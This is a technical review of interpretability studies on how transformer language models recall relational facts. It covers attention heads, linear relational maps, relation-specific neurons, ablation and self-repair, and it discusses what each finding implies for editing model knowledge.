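For most relations, k is 10, or 25 in the Llama-3.1 models, which have a larger vocabulary. The best head in GPT-2 XL scored 0.98 on 43 country-capital pairs, because the right capital was in its top ten for 42 of them. Elhelo and Geva count a head as implementing a relation if its score φ is at least 0.15. They tested this threshold on random matrices with the same mean and spread as the real ones. No random matrix passed in five of the six models. In GPT-2 XL, 5 passed, compared with 250 of the model's 1,200 trained heads.

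The method covers 20 relations, but many are about language, such as "big" to "bigger" or a word to its first letter. Only five concern knowledge of the world, including countries and their capitals, countries and their languages, and products and their makers. The method can't handle idioms or anything else that pairs of single tokens can't express. The matrix M also doesn't include W_Q and W_K, so it contains no information about when the head attends to the subject.

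The heads that MAPS finds take in a subject and produce its object, so they are specialised subject heads rather than relation heads as Chughtai and colleagues describe them. A head that responds to "is located in" and raises the scores of all countries would score nothing in MAPS for the pair (Paris, France) unless it also responded to "Paris". The heads that MAPS finds also resemble the linear relational maps that other researchers fit to a model from outside, because each head applies a fixed matrix to the subject.

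A head's weights predict its behaviour fairly well. The researchers fed Llama-3.1-8B neutral prompts such as "This is a document about England" and measured how often each head raised the right object. Across heads, the correlation with φ was 0.85 for capitals and 0.62 for languages, but only 0.49 for products and their makers. Because the England prompt doesn't mention capitals, the result also suggests that heads with a high φ for capitals raise "London" whether or not anyone has asked for it.

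To check for a causal effect, Elhelo and Geva zeroed the outputs of the highest-scoring heads at the last token, removing more heads until accuracy reached zero or they hit a limit. The results for "The capital of X is" were as follows.

| Model | Heads with φ ≥ 0.15 | Heads removed | Accuracy before | After removal | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 60 | 38 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
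| Pythia-6.9B | 26 | 45 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-12B | 31 | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 19 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 26 | 118 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.85 |

This is strong evidence that these heads matter for capitals, and accuracy on the control tasks barely changed (from 0.89 to 0.90 in Pythia-12B). However, a relation counted as a control only if it shared fewer than 15% of the heads in question. That rule makes sense for showing that the heads do something specific, but it excludes the relations that removing them would be most likely to harm. For capitals, it would be especially useful to know the effect on languages.

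Removing heads affected other relations less, especially in the Llama models. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing 133 heads lowered accuracy on official languages only from 0.96 to 0.90. Removing 59 heads for products and their makers lowered accuracy on that relation from 0.67 to 0.64. Either other components already perform the same function, or they take over when these heads are removed.

Many heads implement a given relation to some degree, and their scores spread over a wide range, so they don't form a small, separate group. Elhelo and Geva point out that this matters for localisation and editing. Many heads also serve several purposes. In GPT-2 XL, 38% of the classified heads implement relations from more than one of the four categories (knowledge, language, translation and simple algorithms), compared with 11% in Llama-3.1-70B. Between 20% and 36% of the classified heads, depending on the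 model, suppress the correct objects of at least one relation, so setting such a head to zero would make those answers more likely.

### Probes on head contributions

In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) asked whether one can tell from the heads' outputs which relation the model is dealing with. They used FewRel, a collection of sentences with labelled relations, and tested four instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion parameters. Each model first read a sentence with both entities blanked out and then filled in the blanks. Just before the model produced the second entity, they recorded what every head added to the residual stream. They then selected the 3,000 most informative numbers for each relation and trained a linear classifier, or probe, on them.

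In the easier test, the probe has five examples of each of five relations and must classify new sentences, so chance accuracy is 20%. The probe reached 91.09% with Llama-3.1-8B and close to 90% or more with the other models. Using the combined output of the attention layers, which merges the heads, gave 86.79% for the same Llama model. Accuracy dropped to 64.59% when the probe used only what each head had copied from the last token of the first entity. Most of the signal about the relation therefore comes from other tokens, which fits with heads that read the relation words.

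Telling all 16 relations apart was harder. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 67% to 72% across the models. Scores varied much more between relations than between models. With Llama-3.1-8B, the probe scored 99.24% for "constellation" (which constellation a star belongs to) but only 39.76% for "part of".

Precision tended to be lower for relations with many possible objects and for relations whose entity pairs were often connected by other relations as well. Both are true of "part of". Popovič and Färber suggest that the model may represent such relations in overlapping directions, as one would expect from superposition, though they can't distinguish this from other explanations. Precision tended to be higher when the examples were worded similarly, but only 5% to 8% of the probe's errors seemed to result from relying on typical words.

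They also calculated how much each head contributed to the probe's decisions, by multiplying the recorded numbers by the weights that separate the chosen relation from its competitors, and counted the heads needed to make up 95% of the total. The probe was more precise on relations for which it needed fewer heads. As Popovič and Färber emphasise, the scores explain the probe's decisions and not the model's own computation, so an editor can't use them to tell which relations have a compact mechanism. A probe can rely on one head even if the model uses fifty, and the researchers did not intervene on any head to check. The correlation also rests on only 16 relations.

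### What an edit to these heads would do

Relation heads do well on the first of the four tests for a relation mechanism. In Pythia-2.8B, exchanging their outputs between subjects made little difference, and in the larger model they still worked for all athletes after the researchers blocked the leak from the subject. Heads that start from the subject are less reliable. L26H8, a mixed head for "is in the country of", strongly raises "Italy" for the Colosseum and "France" for the Eiffel Tower. For the Taj Mahal, the head's top tokens are "Paris" and "French", and "India" ranks below 22,000th.

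These heads only partly pass the second test. L13H31 is an important relation head for sports as well as countries. When Chughtai and colleagues ran 10,000 varied factual prompts through the model, the tokens this head raised most were about places and positions, but also included "languages" and "professions". They guess that the head treats a sport as the beginning of a place name, as in "basketball stadium". Editing the head to change answers about location could therefore also change answers about athletes.

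The causal evidence is good for some relations, such as countries, and poor for others, such as macronutrients. It applies only to groups of heads, because nobody removed the relation heads one at a time in these experiments.

None of the four studies edited a fact by changing a model's weights, so the fourth test remains open, but the invented logits indicate what to expect. Suppose an editor wants to place Paris in Italy and changes the relation head so that it adds a further 3 to "Italy". The sum for "Italy" rises to 6.0 and overtakes "France" at 5.3. But the relation head has the same output for every city, so "Italy" also gains 3 for Marseille and Madrid. The model now places every city in Italy if the city's own country led "Italy" by less than 3. A smaller change doesn't solve the problem, because it would stop moving Paris to Italy before it stopped misplacing other cities.

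Changing a whole relation is more promising, at least for replacing one type of answer with another. To make the model answer location questions with continents, an editor could alter the relation heads so that they raise the scores for "Europe" and "Asia" instead of countries, and rely on the subject heads to favour the right continent. In Pythia-2.8B, "Europe" was already the thirteenth most likely continuation of the prompt about the Eiffel Tower's country. The editor would probably have to change the MLP layers too, because they would still raise the scores for countries.

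Deleting a relation this way would be much harder. If a developer disabled the relation heads to stop a model from revealing home addresses, the subject heads could still make the address a more likely answer whenever the person's name appears, just as they make "basketball" more likely in answer to a question about countries. Removing the heads that map subjects to objects is more direct. After that removal, three of the five models never named the right capital, but Llama-3.1-70B still did so 29% of the time.

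## Fitting one linear map to each relation

Many heads contribute to each answer, and removing them doesn't always remove the relation. One can also ignore the individual components and test whether the whole computation from subject to answer amounts to one simple function per relation. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that for about half of the relations they tested, one matrix and one constant vector reproduce most of the model's answers.

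### From the Jacobian to a map

Let s be the residual stream at the last token of the subject, after some layer l. Let o be the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, after the final layer. For a prompt c that expresses the relation, the rest of the model turns s into o:

o = F(s, c)

F includes all the attention heads and MLP layers after layer l, so it is not linear. Close to one particular subject s₀, however, its tangent is a good approximation:

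F(s, c) ≈ F(s₀, c) + J(s − s₀)

J is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of F. Its entry in row i and column k measures how fast coordinate i of the output changes as coordinate k of the subject vector changes. The right-hand side equals Js + b, where b = F(s₀, c) − Js₀.

A tangent taken at Paris may be of little use for Milan. Hernandez and colleagues therefore compute the tangent for eight subjects of the relation and average the results:

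W = mean of Jᵢ, b = mean of [F(sᵢ, cᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ]

While they compute the Jacobian for one subject, the prompt also contains the other seven subjects with their objects, which makes it clear to the model what kind of answer comes next. The finished linear relational map is

LRE(s) = βWs + b

The factor β corrects for a side effect of normalisation. Transformers repeatedly rescale their vectors to a standard length, so W predicts the direction of a change in the output roughly correctly but underestimates its size. When the subject changed from one athlete to another, GPT-J's output for the sport relation changed about 2.5 times as much as W predicted. When it changed from one country to another, the output for the capital relation changed about 4.2 times as much as predicted. The researchers chose β = 2.25 for all relations in GPT-J. The map includes b and β, unlike the linear relational embedding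 that Hinton introduced in 1986, which *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) describes as a matrix alone.

### How often the map agrees with the model

A map's faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model rank the same token first. Hernandez and colleagues collected more than 10,000 facts in 47 relations, of which 26 are factual and the others concern language, common sense or biases such as the gender associated with an occupation. They used only facts that GPT-J completes correctly and repeated each measurement with 24 random draws of the eight examples.

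They list scores for 46 of the relations, 22 of them above 0.60. The last column of this selection comes from an experiment in which they ran the map backwards.

| Relation | Different objects | Faithfulness | Success of inverted map |
|---|---|---|---|
| adjective to comparative | 57 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| occupation to gender | 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| country to largest city | 24 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| country to capital | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
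| athlete to sport | 5 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| city to country | 21 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| landmark to country | 91 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| company to headquarters | 163 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| person to father | 968 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| company to chief executive | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

The average score across all relations is 0.59. Without the correction (β = 1), it is 0.43. With β = 0, the map gives the same answer for every subject and still scores 0.17. A high score therefore means less when a relation has few possible answers.

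The city-to-country relation, which links Paris to France, reaches only 0.44. Results are worst when the answers are names of people or companies. GPT-J correctly names the chief executives of dozens of companies, but no linear method the researchers tried exceeded 6% on that relation. They suspect the model cannot encode so many possible names linearly at a single layer.

The wording of the prompt made little difference, with four prompts for capitals giving scores between 0.84 and 0.87. The choice of layer mattered much more. For the sport relation, the map worked on subject vectors up to layer 17 of GPT-J and then failed abruptly. When the researchers removed the relation words, so that the sport directly followed the athlete's name, faithfulness kept rising in the later layers. They suggest that late layers overwrite the vector's information about the subject with information for predicting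 the next word.

The map can also recover an answer that the model doesn't give. The researchers misled GPT-J with prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital of England is Oslo," and then asked for the capital. The model ranked the true answer first in 2% of cases, while the map, applied to the last mention of the subject, did so in 54%.

### When a low score reflects the method

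A low faithfulness score could mean that the model computes the relation non-linearly, or that an average of eight tangents is a poor fit. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) consider the Jacobian approximation crude and train a linear probe instead. The probe takes the model's vector for a sentence alone and predicts the probabilities the model gives to a few possible answers when the prompt also contains a question. For a question about the tense of a sentence, the KL divergence between the probe's probabilities and the model's was about 0.02 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.23 in Gemma-2-2B. They found linear structure that the Jacobian method missed, though its strength varied with the model, the layer and the phrasing of the question. Most of their questions concern whole sentences, so the results may not apply to facts about named subjects.

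Using trained probes, Ravfogel and colleagues likewise found linear encoding of facts where the Jacobian method had found none. However, a map derived from the model's derivatives is less likely than a trained probe to pick up information the model doesn't use.

Scores can be misleadingly high, too. The university relation has 69 different objects but only 37 different first tokens in GPT-J, mainly because so many names start with "University". The map can therefore match the model's first token without identifying the university. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found a more extreme case in OLMo-3-7B. Two relations, for presidents' birth years and election years, had perfect faithfulness because the map and the model both predicted a space. After they moved the space into the prompt, the scores fell to 0.74 and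 0.79.

Their main finding is that one can predict much of a map's faithfulness without knowing the relation. They took the Jacobians for the neutral prompt "{} is known for" and computed, for each subject,

mean of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)

where the sᵢ are other subjects of the same type. They decoded this vector into a ranking of tokens and looked up the rank of the answer that the model gives when asked about the relation. Across 28 relations, the typical rank correlated with faithfulness at 0.74 in OLMo-3-7B, and at 0.43 to 0.69 in six other models. A linear map therefore seems to work mainly when the answer is already prominent in the subject's vector. Within a single relation, the median correlation was only 0.24, so the method is a poor guide to individual facts. Rohweder and colleagues blame this partly on ambiguous names. For example, the model seemed to confuse the actor Barry Sobel with a rabbi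 called Henry Sobel.

### Running the map backwards

If the map describes how the model gets from subject to object, its inverse should indicate how to change the subject vector to obtain a different object. Hernandez and colleagues illustrate this with the musicians Miles Davis, who played the trumpet, and Cat Stevens, who plays the guitar. Let o be the model's output vector for Davis and o′ the one for Stevens. Subtracting the two versions of the map's equation removes b, and the change to the subject vector is

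Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

The formula leaves out a factor of 1/β because the edits worked better with a larger change. The researchers replace s with s + Δs while the model processes "Miles Davis plays the", and they count the edit as a success if "guitar" becomes the most probable next token.

The exact inverse doesn't work well in practice. Suppose W = [[2, 0], [0, 0.01]] and the desired change in the output is (2, 0.1). The inverse gives Δs = (1, 10), which lies almost entirely in a direction that barely affects the output. Keeping only the larger of the two singular values, 2 and 0.01, gives (1, 0). Hernandez and colleagues used truncated inverses like this, keeping between 17 and 243 of the 4,096 singular values, depending on the relation.

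On average, 81% of edits succeeded when the layer and the number of singular values were chosen for each relation to maximise success. Editing tended to work better on relations with more faithful maps (correlation 0.84). For almost all relations, editing succeeded more often than the map predicted the right answer. For example, the city-to-country map predicted the right country 44% of the time, while edits using its inverse produced the intended country 89% of the time. An edit can succeed even when the map predicts poorly because it needs only the difference between two outputs, which doesn't depend on b.

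This is causal evidence that the model uses the directions in W. However, the edit changes a temporary vector in one run of the model, so the next prompt about Miles Davis again produces "trumpet". The success criterion also doesn't cover his other properties. Since s + Δs approximates the vector for Cat Stevens, the edit could transfer Stevens's nationality as well as his instrument. Ravfogel and colleagues checked for such side effects in their small trained networks, where similar swaps changed the answer for the chosen relation and left the other relations largely unaffected. Those networks had enough room for every relation, but a language model may not.

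### A summary of many layers

W isn't one of the model's weight matrices, so an editor can't make a lasting change just by replacing it. GPT-J has 28 layers, and the map for capitals starts from the subject vector after layer 3, so it covers more than twenty layers of attention heads and MLPs. By the chain rule, the Jacobian is a sum over all the routes by which a change at the subject token can reach the last token. Each route contributes the product of the derivatives along it, and these derivatives depend on the prompt as well as the weights.

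The same weights therefore produce a different W for each relation because the prompt is different. Replacing the capital map would require changing weights in many layers so that the sum changes for prompts about capitals but stays the same for all other prompts. As with two matrices in series, many different edits could produce the same new map. Here, though, there are far more factors, all of them shared with other relations, and the fitted map doesn't show which ones to change.

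### Compressing 47 maps into one small network

The maps could still reveal how the model organises its relations. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, studied them as a collection. A map for GPT-J has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or about 16.8 million, so 47 of them have about 788 million. The researchers replaced all of them with a single small network that takes in the relation and returns its matrix:

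W_r = P_O (z₁G₁ + … + zₙGₙ) P_S

P_S compresses the subject vector from 4,096 to m dimensions, and P_O expands the result back to 4,096. All relations share the m × m matrices G₁ to Gₙ and differ only in the n numbers z, which the network calculates from the relation's embedding with one more matrix. With m = 100 and n = 8, which is within the searched range, the network has 4,096 × (100 + 8 + 100) + 8 × 100² ≈ 932,000 parameters, not counting the constants b.

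Networks with fewer than a million parameters were more faithful than the Jacobian maps, whose faithfulness averaged 0.41. This comparison favours the networks. Christ and colleagues trained them on the correct objects, whereas each Jacobian map used eight examples. Their formula for the Jacobian maps also omits the correction β, and 0.41 is close to the 0.43 that Hernandez and colleagues obtained without it. Christ and colleagues also count a prediction as faithful if it matches the true object, rather than the model's own answer. The shared networks also did better than a fairer baseline, which trains a separate low-rank matrix for each relation in the same way.

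The networks did less well on facts left out of training. In a larger collection of 79 relations, they scored 0.42 on average, compared with 0.30 for always guessing the most common object. They did better than that guess on 49 relations, equally well on 8 and worse on 22.

### Applying a map to the wrong relation

To find out why the maps compress so well, Christ and colleagues applied each map to the subjects of every other relation. In the resulting table, the entry in row j and column l is the faithfulness of relation j's map on the facts of relation l. If maps are specific to their relations, only the diagonal should have high scores.

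The scores below are invented. They cover two properties, country and language, for two types of subject.

| Map fitted to | City: country | City: language | Writer: country | Writer: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City: country | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| City: language | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Writer: country | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| Writer: language | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.86 |
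| Most common object | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Every map does best on its own relation, yet the two country maps are nearly interchangeable. One way to quantify this is to compare a borrowed map with the column's own map, after subtracting what guessing would achieve:

(borrowed − guess) / (own − guess)

For writers' countries, the city map retains (0.78 − 0.12) / (0.82 − 0.12), or 94%, of the advantage over guessing, and the share in the other direction is 93%. These two maps extract the property "country of" from either type of subject. The language maps retain only 0% and 21%, so they are specific to their relations. The city map's score of 0.30 on writers' languages is no better than the score from always giving the most common language.

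In the real table for the original 47 relations, most maps did best on their own relation, but several scores on other relations exceeded 0.7. The researchers then built the collection of 79 relations with deliberate overlaps and found groups of interchangeable maps. One group covered relations whose objects are countries, and another covered antonyms. Similar groups appeared in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-NeoX-20B.

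Three maps predict the gender associated with a characteristic, a university degree or an occupation. They scored about 0.65 on each other's subjects, roughly as well as on their own, and the occupation map did better on characteristics than the characteristic map did. But with only two possible answers, always giving the more common one scores at least 0.5, so most of the 0.65 could come from guessing.

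Some overlaps have little to do with meaning. The map from a word to its first letter also works for superlatives, probably because many superlatives start with the same token as the adjective. Another group contains relations whose answer is already in the subject's name, such as theorems named after mathematicians, so its maps only need to copy the answer. Some expected groups did not form. The maps for relations about age didn't work for each other's relations at all, and those for gender split into one group for roles and another for people's names.

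Christ and colleagues also tested whether the shared network can produce a map for a relation it wasn't trained on. They held out 20 of the 79 relations, and the network did better than guessing on 15 of them and better than the Jacobian map on 12. Except in arithmetic, it succeeded only if the training set contained a relation so similar that the two maps were practically interchangeable. On arithmetic relations such as "plus 6" and "minus 13", the network's maps for unseen relations were right 96% of the time. These relations are densely spaced and differ only in a number, unlike those for capitals, professions and chief executives.

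### Properties or relations?

Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly extract coarse properties such as "country of" or "gender of". Most maps still do best on their own relation, but this is compatible with maps that extract either a coarse property or a specific relation, because the original 47 relations rarely share a property. For example, only one relation in the collection has sports as objects, so a map for "sport of" would score highest on that relation even if it worked for any subject that has a sport. Only pairs of relations with the same kind of object can separate the two explanations.

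Even such pairs need care. The original data includes 18 countries in both the capital and largest-city relations, and in 9 of them the capital is also the largest city. For those 9 countries, a map for one relation would get the other's answers right by coincidence.

Rohweder and colleagues avoided the problem by using 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city. They also swapped only the matrix W between the two relations' maps, leaving each map's constant b in place. They did the same with the sports and playing positions of 24 athletes. The table lists the number of correct answers.

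| Relation | Subjects | Original map | W from the other relation | b alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| playing position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 6 |

The map for capitals still gives 12 capitals when its matrix W is replaced with the one for largest cities. The relation is therefore mostly encoded in b, while W mainly passes on the model's information about the subject. The matrices aren't fully interchangeable, since one from a prompt about currencies gave only 6 capitals and 5 largest cities. The experiment is small, and the original maps got only 12 of the 22 countries right. The same test wasn't possible with fathers and mothers, where both answers are people's names, because those maps almost never work.

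These results can reconcile the two findings. Christ and colleagues swapped W and b together, so a map could fail on another relation because of its constant b, even if its matrix W would have worked for both. The relation-specific part would then be a single vector, the same for all subjects. Relation heads in Pythia-2.8B also have nearly the same effect for every subject, so they and the MLP layers at the last token would be natural places to look for the origin of b. Rohweder and colleagues did not trace b to any component.

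## Switching off the neurons tied to a relation

The vector that seems to encode a relation could come from the MLP layers, which contain hundreds of thousands of neurons. Some of these might respond to "is located in" regardless of the city. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for such neurons in Llama-2 models. They switched off the best candidates for one relation and counted the facts the model could no longer complete.

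### Choosing 3,000 neurons

Liu and colleagues used the 12 relations in Hernandez and colleagues' collection with more than 300 facts each. They set aside 50 facts per relation for testing and turned the rest into prompts such as "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:". They kept only the prompts the model answered correctly, since a neuron that helps with recall should be active when recall succeeds.

The word "neuron" has a broad meaning here. An MLP layer in Llama-2 has two input matrices, whose results it multiplies entry by entry (∘), and one output matrix:

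MLP(x) = W_down [σ(W_gate x) ∘ (W_up x)]

Each entry of the three matrix products counts as a neuron. The 7B model (seven billion parameters) therefore has 11,008 + 11,008 + 4,096 = 26,112 neurons per layer, or 835,584 over 32 layers. Zeroing an entry of W_gate x silences the same hidden unit as zeroing the matching entry of W_up x. Zeroing an entry of the last product removes one coordinate of what the layer adds to the residual stream.

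To rank the neurons for a relation, the researchers mixed its prompts with four times as many prompts from other relations. For each neuron, they averaged its output over the tokens of each prompt and sorted the prompts by this average. They then scored the neuron by its average precision. For each prompt of the relation, they took the share of prompts at that rank or higher that belong to the relation, and then averaged these shares. If a relation has two prompts and they come first and third, the score is (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. A neuron that has nothing to do with the relation would score about 0.2.

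Liu and colleagues took the 3,000 highest-scoring neurons as the relation's candidates, which is 0.36% of all neurons in the 7B model and 0.23% in the 13B model. Most are in the middle layers. A high score, like a successful probe, doesn't show that the model uses the neuron, so they set all 3,000 outputs to zero, let the model generate two tokens and compared these with the first two tokens of the right answer.

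### Facts about subjects the search never used

For most relations, switching off the chosen neurons markedly reduced accuracy on the 50 held-out facts in both models. Switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference. The held-out subjects didn't appear among the relation's prompts during the search, so the chosen neurons can't simply store memories of particular companies or athletes. This is good evidence that they help the models recall facts about many subjects.

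For a few relations, switching off a very small set of neurons lowers accuracy substantially. In the 7B model, switching off 50 neurons, about one in 17,000, reduced accuracy at naming a star's constellation from 80% to 50%, and the relation between musicians and their instruments was similarly sensitive. Average accuracy on other relations stayed stable when up to about 3,000 neurons were switched off. This is a more convincing control than switching off random neurons, because it shows that the same intervention leaves most of the model's recall intact.

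The neurons also respond to prompts in other languages. Liu and colleagues translated the test prompts into five languages and switched off the neurons they had found with English prompts. In the 7B model, accuracy fell in nearly all the languages. There were exceptions in the 13B model, where switching off the neurons for landmarks and their countries wiped out the relation in English but not in German.

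However, that English result was the only one in which switching off 3,000 neurons reduced accuracy on a relation to zero. In the 7B model, switching off 50,000 neurons (6% of the total) still left accuracy on people's occupations at about 20%. Switching off the 50,000 highest-ranked neurons for company headquarters brought accuracy on every relation close to zero, probably because some of these neurons are necessary for generating any text. The same number of neurons can therefore be too few to remove one relation but enough to break the model for another. Liu and colleagues suspect that relations with few possible objects depend on fewer neurons, but they did not test this separately.

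### Neurons that serve several relations

Two random sets of 3,000 neurons from the 7B model would have about 11 in common. The sets for fathers and mothers share 2,053. These two relations also share many of their subjects, mostly celebrities, so some of the common neurons may respond to those people rather than to the relations. Shared subjects don't explain the overlap between occupations and sporting positions, which have almost no subjects in common and still share 297 neurons.

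Overlap turned out to be a poor guide to damage. Liu and colleagues measured the damage as the relative loss of accuracy:

drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

In both models, switching off the neurons for an athlete's sport greatly reduced accuracy on playing positions, but switching off the neurons for playing positions did not greatly reduce accuracy on sports. Perhaps the model has to identify the sport before it can name a position. Switching off the neurons for a star's constellation reduced accuracy on the continents of landmarks, although stars and landmarks have little in common beyond having a location.

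Removing the neurons for one relation sometimes improved accuracy on another. In the 7B model, accuracy on mothers rose in 5 of the 11 cases where another relation's neurons were removed. One answer out of 50 is worth two percentage points, so small gains could be chance, but Liu and colleagues propose that neurons for one relation can interfere with another. Removing the neurons for the countries of landmarks improved accuracy on their continents in the 7B model and harmed it in the 13B model. The two models show no common pattern of side effects, although they had the same training data, so anyone editing a new model would have to measure the side effects again.

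Part of the overlap seems to come from the types of subject and object. The researchers used prompts with no informative relation ("Lincoln has a") to find neurons that respond to a type of subject, such as companies or landmarks, and ranked them by the same method. The neurons for companies overlapped with those for the chief executive relation, and the neurons for cities overlapped with those for the headquarters relation. Most neurons were tied to either a relation or a type of subject but not both, so the two are largely separate in these models.

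### Losses that add up

Accuracy falls further as more neurons are removed. The newly removed neurons may store the additional facts that are lost, or those facts may depend on the whole set and fail only when enough of it is missing. To test this in the 7B model, Liu and colleagues took every answer the model still got right without the top 1,000 neurons but got wrong without the top 3,000. They then removed only the 2,000 neurons ranked 1,001 to 3,000.

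| Relation | Lost between 1,000 and 3,000 | Also lost with only the extra 2,000 removed |
|---|---|---|
| company to chief executive | 11 | 2 |
| company to headquarters | 5 | 0 |
| landmark to continent | 6 | 2 |
| landmark to country | 6 | 0 |
| person to father | 6 | 2 |
| person to mother | 7 | 5 |
| person to occupation | 8 | 1 |
| person to instrument | 3 | 0 |
| athlete to sport | 8 | 0 |
| athlete to position | 20 | 11 |
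| product to company | 9 | 2 |
| star to constellation | 14 | 0 |
| Total | 103 | 25 |

Removing the extra 2,000 neurons alone made the model lose 25 of these 103 answers, though it should have lost all of them if those neurons stored the answers. It lost the other 78 only when both groups were removed.

Simple addition can produce this result. Suppose "Perseus" leads the next most likely constellation by 3 logits, with the top 1,000 neurons contributing 2, the next 2,000 contributing 2, and the rest of the network contributing −1. Removing either group leaves a lead of 1, and the model still answers correctly. Removing both makes the lead −1, so the model answers incorrectly. Liu and colleagues conclude in the EMNLP version of their abstract that several neurons jointly process a fact and no single neuron fully encodes it.

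The case would be stronger with one more control: switching off the top 1,000 neurons together with 2,000 random ones. Once an answer has lost most of its lead, almost any further damage might displace it. Sixteen of the 25 exceptions concern mothers and playing positions, and for these answers the lower-ranked neurons mattered more than the top 1,000. A neuron's rank is therefore not a reliable measure of its importance to a given fact.

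### Why some facts survive

Liu and colleagues suspected that a model stores frequent facts more robustly. Llama-2's training data isn't public, so they counted the documents that mention both the subject and the object of a fact in Dolma, an open collection of three trillion tokens. They then compared the facts that survived the removal of 3,000 neurons with those that did not.

The surviving facts were more frequent on average than the others in all but three relations for the 7B model and all but two for the 13B model. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test comparing the two groups across relations gave p-values of 0.11 and 0.03, which is weak evidence for the smaller model and moderate evidence for the larger one. Frequent facts probably also have a larger lead over alternative answers before the neurons are switched off, which would help them survive even if the model stored all the facts in the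 same way.

Switching off a relation's neurons would therefore edit the model unevenly. Its output might no longer correctly name the head of an obscure company but still correctly name the chief executives of the most famous companies.

### Self-repair

A fact can also survive because the rest of the network changes its behaviour after the removal. Researchers call this self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied it in a seven-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts and compared two quantities:

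- The direct effect is the layer's own contribution to the logit of the model's top answer, as in direct logit attribution.
- The total effect is how far that logit falls when the later layers recompute their outputs without the missing contribution.

For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the layer's direct contribution to the logit, even though removing a layer can also disrupt later ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attention layer adds 2.0 to the top answer's logit. When that layer is removed, a later attention layer raises its own contribution from 0.5 to 1.2, and a late MLP layer that normally lowers the logit by 1.0 lowers it by only 0.3. These changes restore 1.4, so the logit falls by 0.6 and the removed layer looks less than a third as important as it was.

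McGrath and colleagues observed both kinds of compensation, which restored about 70% of the loss at middle layers. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the removed contribution explained 92% of the variation in how much the later layers compensated. Dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, can't have caused the compensation because the model was trained without it.

The experiment on relation neurons measures total effects, so it may understate what those neurons do in the intact model. It isn't clear by how much, since McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers and Liu and colleagues removed neurons scattered over many layers.

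Self-repair can be explained without assuming, as the term suggests, that the network detects damage and reacts to it. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, even in ordinary runs. The correction grows with the previous layer's contribution, so removing a contribution also removes the correction to it, and the net loss is smaller than the contribution.

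Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, make a similar argument for individual neurons. They had four models, including Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two core neurons accounted for 53 to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons with a dose λ, where 1 is the normal value, −1 is the value for the opposite statement and 0 is halfway between. They found that the contribution E of a later unit roughly follows a straight line:

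E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core neurons. A unit with negative γ always counteracts the core neurons, but less so as their signal weakens. After an ablation, it therefore appears to compensate for the lost signal, although it still follows the same rule. Of 81 later units that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The earlier *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) concluded that this apparent compensation probably has no single explanation, and Ahmad and colleagues tested theirs mainly on one task with a one-word answer.

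### Zero is not always neutral

Ablation can also overstate a neuron's role. Suppose a neuron outputs 3 on prompts about location and 1 on other prompts. An output of 2, the midpoint, would indicate neither kind. Setting the neuron to 0 puts it twice as far from the midpoint as its usual output on other prompts. The dose is −2 in the notation of Ahmad and colleagues, so the intervention adds a misleading signal as well as removing the useful one. For a neuron that outputs 1 and −1 instead, 0 is the midpoint. Liu and colleagues set thousands of neurons to zero at once, and the dose presumably differed from neuron to neuron.

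*Darkness Visible* (2026) tested "knowledge neurons", which an earlier method had selected for their strong influence on a factual answer. Setting them to zero raised the probability of the right answer on 17 of 20 prompts, by up to 24.3 percentage points, and lowered it noticeably on only one. Many of the neurons recurred across unrelated facts. A neuron that strongly influences an answer may therefore be suppressing it, and may have no special connection to the fact or its relation.

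### Newer models and a second look at the method

Evidence from models newer than Llama-2 is mostly indirect. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) examined neurons in Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.5 that matter when a prompt contains a negation. In the smallest Gemma model, restoring 256 selected neurons shifted a normalised gap in log-probability by 22.0%, compared with −0.3% for matched random neurons. On average, only 21.5% of the 256 most important neurons for a single relation were also among the 256 most important overall. Negation therefore seems to involve partly different neurons for each relation, even though it means the same thing in all of them. However, some relations had few examples, so sampling noise may account for part of the difference.

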